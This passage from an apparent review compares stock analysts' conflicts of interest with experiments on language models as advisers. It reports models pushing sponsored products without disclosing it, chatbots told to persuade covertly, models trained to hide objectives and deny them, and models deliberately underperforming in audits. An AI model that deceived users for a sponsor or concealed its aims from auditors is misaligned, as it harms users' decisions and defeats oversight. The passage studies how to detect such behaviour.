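Rule 2711 also requires every research report to state what percentage of the firm's ratings are "buy", "hold" and "sell", according to *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* (Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, 2020). These percentages help the decision maker interpret the adviser's scale, but unlike mandatory disclosure in the models, they don't reveal his bias. If a firm rates 80% of stocks "buy" and ranks them honestly, she knows that "buy" rules out only the worst fifth.

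Brokerage firms responded by shortening their rating scales. Before the settlement, 85% of recommendations were on a five-category scale, from "strong buy" to "strong sell". Afterwards fewer than 20% were, and most firms used only "buy", "hold" and "sell".

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative. Recommendations became less informative overall. Analysts affiliated with a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it favourably, but they were still reluctant to rate it pessimistically.

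The changes in frequency and informativeness don't require analysts to have become more honest. Suppose the quality of stocks is uniform between 0 and 1 and analysts always rank them truthfully. Under the old scale they say "strong buy" above 0.6, "buy" between 0.2 and 0.6, and "hold" below 0.2. Under the new one they say "buy" above 0.5 and "hold" below it. (Ignore "sell" ratings, which were rare under the old scale.) An investor who understands both scales sees these changes:

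| | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks rated "buy" or better | 80% | 50% |
| Their average quality, compared with all stocks | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Average quality of "hold" stocks, compared with all stocks | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Investor's expected loss | 0.0113 | 0.0208 |

Kadan and colleagues found that after the reforms, "buy" recommendations became more informative and "hold" recommendations less so, and that investors learned less from recommendations overall. The link between affiliation and favourable ratings also weakened. This is better evidence that the reforms reduced bias, because the link wouldn't have weakened if all analysts had just shifted their rating scale equally.

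### Why the reforms can't isolate disclosure

Firms had to disclose more at the same time as they separated research from banking, paid penalties and began distributing independent research. Most also changed their rating scales. Tseng and Wilson (2019), in *Changes in Recommendation Rating Systems, Analyst Optimism, and Investor Response*, found that the fall in optimism around mergers and share sales was concentrated among analysts whose firms had moved to three rating categories. The new scale may have caused the fall, or the firms that adopted it may have been under the most pressure to reform. Tseng and Wilson note that all but one of the twelve banks that signed the settlement switched immediately, which makes it very difficult to separate the effect of the scale from that of the other terms.

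Comparing the ten original banks with other firms doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure either, because Rule 2711 applied to both groups. Comparing the years before and after has other problems. As Chen and Palmon (2022) note, Regulation Fair Disclosure had restricted private communication between managers and analysts in 2000. That could have made recommendations less informative even if conflicts of interest had stayed the same. Share prices had also collapsed, which gave honest analysts reason to be less optimistic, and the scandals had made small investors more suspicious.

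*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017) reports that regulators had relaxed some of the settlement's provisions by 2017.

Analysts also used the label "top pick", for the one stock they believed in most, to restore some of the detail that the three-category scale had removed. Birru and colleagues counted 5 top picks in 2000 and an average of 267 a year between 2005 and 2016, mostly from firms that had switched to three categories.

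A biased analyst can use a "strong buy" rating as freely as an honest one, but a top pick is harder to abuse because an analyst can have only one at a time. If he chooses a client of his bank, he has to pass over the stock he thinks is best. Top picks earned about 1.33% a month after adjusting for the stocks' characteristics, compared with 0.51% for the same analysts' "buy" ratings. Conflicts of interest still seem to matter, since companies whose shares the bank had recently sold were almost twice as likely as others to become top picks, and they were overrepresented among the worst-performing picks.

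Institutions bought more heavily than usual after analysts announced picks that later did well, and less heavily after picks that later did badly. Individual investors didn't distinguish between the two. Birru and colleagues acknowledge that research on ratings in general is divided on whether institutions can tell good advice from bad. Their results suggest that the difference between institutions and individuals persisted long after the reforms.

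## Experiments with language models as advisers

An investor who distrusts a stock analyst can look up which bank employs him. But a user who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy can't see what the language model's training rewarded or read its system prompt, the instructions that the chatbot's operator gives the model before the conversation starts. Either could have given the model an aim other than helping her, and she doesn't know which laptop that aim would favour.

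Operators have a motive to introduce such an aim. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT was earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Advertising needn't bias the advice, because an operator can show advertisements separately and leave the answer unchanged. *LLMAdBench* (2026) attributes this approach to OpenAI and Perplexity. But users can't easily check that the answer is unaffected.

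### A cheap-talk game with a known bias

The preprint by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, in which eight language models play the adviser in the uniform game, comes closest to the theory. Each prompt gave the model the state θ to six decimal places, described the model's own payoff, and asked for one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. Every model saw the same 200 states for each combination of bias and prompt version. With later additions, the study covers 39,569 requests.

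A statistical program called a decoder played the decision maker in place of a person. It learned to predict θ from a model's messages, and its prediction served as the action. The researchers fitted the decoder separately for each model, bias and prompt, so it could learn the size and direction of any exaggeration.

To measure how much the messages revealed, the researchers divided the range of states into 20 equal bins and calculated what share of the information about the correct bin the messages carried. A score of 1 means the messages always identify the bin, and 0 means they carry no information about it. The averages below exclude Llama-3.3-70B because 16.4% of its replies broke the required format, above the 10% limit the researchers had set in advance.

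| Bias b | Score of the models' messages | Score of the most informative equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 4.5 |

The models revealed far more than equilibrium allows, mostly because they used linear exaggeration, reporting θ + b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that value. Following this rule exactly would give a score of about 1 at every bias, so the falling scores suggest that the models followed it less closely as the bias grew. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

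Exaggerating gained the models nothing, because the decoder learned to subtract the exaggeration. At b = 0.12, the median loss for a model was 0.0163, slightly more than the 0.0144 it would have lost if the decision maker had always chosen θ. The difference implies a loss of about 0.002 for the decision maker, compared with 0.0352 in the best equilibrium.

### What the models could do when prompted

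In a further version of the prompt, the researchers told the models that the equilibrium consists of intervals and how many there are. Their original decoder misread the replies because it treated the first number in a message as the report. This works for a bare number, but it turns "Interval 7" into 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 into 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoder credited it with only two intervals and a score of 0.170.

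After the researchers changed the decoder to handle each type of message separately, the same messages gave six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. They also counted how often a message named an equilibrium interval that contained θ. This count is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a fitted decoder.

By this count, the four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, often stated the equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated it in 84% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The other four models almost never did.

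It's less clear that the models worked out the equilibrium. When the researchers gave them a number that was two more intervals than any equilibrium allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated the true intervals in 9% to 35% of messages. The other models did so at most 2% of the time. They may have been applying a familiar formula to whatever number they received.

None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium without the hint, and the hint raised the adviser's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Vagueness doesn't help the adviser against this decoder, because the researchers fit it to each strategy after seeing the messages. A human listener who had learned to subtract 0.12 could be fooled by an adviser who began adding 0.24, but a refitted decoder would correct for the change. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the models would behave if further exaggeration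 or vagueness helped the adviser.

### When the direction of the exaggeration is unknown

In that experiment the bias always pushed upward, and the decoder could in effect learn it. Suppose instead that a model reports θ + b or θ − b with equal probability, and that the user knows b but not which rule the model follows. If she reads a report r between b and 1 − b, the state is either r − b or r + b. Both are equally likely, so she chooses r and is wrong by b. Reports outside that range reveal the direction, and she can recover θ exactly. A report is ambiguous with probability 1 − 2b, so her expected loss is

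b²(1 − 2b).

At b = 0.12 this is 0.0109. If she learns the direction, she can correct every report and her loss falls to zero.

For an adviser who exaggerates mechanically, then, disclosure helps, while for the strategic adviser of the earlier models it can hurt. At b = 0.12, the two compare as follows, using the best equilibrium for the strategic one:

| Adviser | Decision maker's loss, direction hidden | Decision maker's loss, direction disclosed |
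|---|---|---|
| Always reports θ plus his bias | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |
| Chooses his messages strategically | 0.0121 | 0.0352 |

The two rows are almost the same when the direction of the bias is hidden, because linear exaggeration is then close to the equilibrium in which the adviser names his ideal action. They differ only near the ends of the range, where a mechanical adviser's extreme numbers reveal his direction. So if a model exaggerates linearly while its bias is hidden, we can't tell which kind of adviser it is without seeing what it does after disclosure.

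A user may also not know whether the model is biased at all. If the model is aligned with probability p and otherwise always adds b, the same reasoning gives a loss of p(1 − p)b²(1 − b). With p = 1/2 and b = 0.12, the loss is about 0.0032, and disclosure again removes it.

No published experiment appears to test either case directly with language models, but the benchmark would need only modest changes to do so. Researchers could draw the sign of the bias at random, fit one decoder to the mixed messages, and tell the model whether the decision maker knows the sign. To test whether the model adapts, they would also have to let it respond to how the decision maker interprets its messages.

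### Models with a sponsor

Several recent studies hide a model's aim from users or auditors, but their settings are further from the theory. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 23 models acted as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested but did not require that the model favour sponsored airlines. A simulated user asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

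Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. A user who knew about the sponsorship but not which model she was using would have had little idea how much to discount the advice.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues used another language model to check the replies and found no false claims about either flight's price, duration or stops.

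These assistants resemble the adviser who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. In theory, such an adviser can't hide much, because the decision maker treats silence as a sign of something to hide. That reasoning is weak here because an assistant with no sponsor would also be silent about sponsorship, so even suspicious users can't infer much from silence.

The user may be able to protect herself without learning about the sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) partly replicates the flight study with twelve models and tests short requests that a user could add to her prompt. The most effective request, which asks for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table may help because it makes the model report the same facts about every option, which leaves less room for selective praise. The theory has no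 equivalent remedy because only the adviser chooses what kind of message to send.

### Labels on sponsored products

The best evidence on disclosure to users comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models. A fifth of the displayed books, picked at random, were "sponsored". Participants expected to receive the book they chose, or could take $1 instead.

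The table shows how often participants chose a sponsored book and how well they could later identify the books the system had promoted. The last column is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
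| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The chat format and the position of the books made little difference, but when the model was instructed to persuade, people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often as they did with the search page.

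That share was 5.7 percentage points lower with disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the standard errors, the effect could plausibly be anything from a one-point rise to a fall of about 12 points, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The two groups also took part in separate studies about three weeks apart, so something other than disclosure may have contributed to the difference.

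Unlike the human advisers in the coin-jar experiment, the models didn't exaggerate more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books when the conflict was hidden, and 64 words longer when the sponsored books were labeled. They also used nearly the same persuasive techniques in both cases, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality when it was disclosed. In this respect the models behaved like the mechanical adviser, whose users should benefit from disclosure, but the models' users made little use of it.

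One reason may be that the label marked the sponsored book, while much of the distortion was in what the models wrote about the others. The models attached warnings and caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them short, flat descriptions. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did more of this, but Salvi and colleagues didn't vary these techniques experimentally, so they can't show that the techniques caused the choices. To correct for the bias, a user would have had to raise her opinion of the unlabeled books.

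Sponsorship was random, so it carried no information about a book's quality. Participants in every group were about equally likely to keep their book instead of taking the dollar. When the researchers revealed the promotion afterwards, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen labels throughout.

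Harm is easier to see when one option is clearly best. In the financial scenarios of *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 31.7% of decisions shifted to the best option after a conversation with a neutral model, compared with 5.3% after a conversation with a model that had a hidden incentive.

The effects of disclosure have had little systematic study, as *LLMAdBench* notes. The paper compares labelled and unlabelled advertisements in four positions around an answer, but it measures which answer people prefer, which may differ from the one that leads them to a good decision.

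### Does a language model have a stable bias?

In the theory, the adviser has a fixed bias b and knows what it is. In the cheap-talk experiment, the prompt specified the model's bias. In other settings, researchers have to estimate a model's bias from its behaviour, and that bias may not be a single number.

When Wu and colleagues reworded the instruction to favour sponsored flights, the models' recommendations didn't change significantly. But the models recommended the more expensive flight to users who seemed well off 64% of the time, and to users who seemed poor 49% of the time. Letting the models reason first widened this gap. Raising the sponsor's commission had no consistent effect, perhaps because many models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate had little room to rise. A user who knew the commission therefore still wouldn't know how strongly the model favoured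 the sponsored flight.

Outsiders can also change a model's bias. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a best option and several slightly worse ones in tasks such as choosing a product or a job candidate. They then added a cue to one of the worse options, such as a claim that 10,000 people had bought it last month. Models often picked that option, even though they could identify the best one. Here, the direction of the bias depends on whoever wrote the product description, and the operator has no conflict of interest to disclose.

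Disclosure helps less when an adviser's bias is unstable, even if the adviser is mechanical. Suppose a model adds 0.12 on average, but the amount varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.05. A user who subtracts 0.12 is still wrong by about 0.05, for a loss of roughly 0.0025. To remove this error, she would need to know how much the model exaggerates on her particular question.

### Whether a model knows its bias and anticipates the reader

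In the theory, an adviser who doesn't know the direction of his bias tells the truth, because he has no way to serve his interest by lying. This doesn't carry over to language models, because their distortions don't depend on a calculation about what they stand to gain. For example, training can make a model describe one company's products more warmly without the model being able to report it.

The evidence on whether models can report their biases is mixed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Many of these models readily confessed when asked, until further training taught them not to. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Asking a model whether it has a bias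 therefore gives some evidence if it confesses, but only weak evidence if it denies having one.

So far, there is little evidence that models anticipate how a reader will discount their advice. Telling them to maximize payoff barely changed their reports in the cheap-talk game, and labels barely changed their sales talk. But they can adapt when told to. The chatbots instructed to hide their persuasion toned it down, and participants became worse at spotting it.

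The strategic party may therefore be the company operating the model, which can watch how users respond to labels and rewrite the system prompt, or train the next model on sales. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024) in which programs learned to play the cheap-talk game by trial and error. The programs' messages tended to become less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. After similar training, a model that now exaggerates mechanically could behave more like the strategic adviser, which would weaken the case for disclosing its bias.

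### Inspection as a substitute for disclosure

If a model can't be trusted to report its bias, outsiders can look for it. Reading the system prompt isn't enough, because the model may not follow it. When Wu and colleagues told some models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every case, frequently more than 90% of the time. An operator who published that instruction would have misled users about the advice.

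Auditors can instead test how the model behaves or examine its internal workings. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier study by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. In another auditing exercise, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming.

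Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a language model so they could repeat the test many times. They built 56 target models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four different ways. The auditor questioned a target and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. These targets may be easier to audit than a commercial model, because such narrow training can leave clear traces. But the auditor was a small model,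 Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

A bias towards particular users can be especially hard to find. One audited model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and the auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation let the auditor find the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool helped because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

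In the earlier example, the model reports θ + 0.12 or θ − 0.12. If an audit finds the direction of the bias 58% of the time and otherwise reports that it found nothing, the user's loss falls from 0.0109 to 0.0046. This calculation overstates the audit's benefit, because an auditor with ten guesses doesn't know which of them is right.

False findings do more harm. A user who corrects the report in the wrong direction because of the audit is off by 2b instead of b, which makes her squared error four times as large. If she always corrects by the full b, the audit has to be right more than 75% of the time to be better than no audit. If she knows how reliable the audit is, she can do better by correcting only partway. For example, if it is right 75% of the time, she should correct by half of b, which reduces her loss from 0.0109 to 0.0082.
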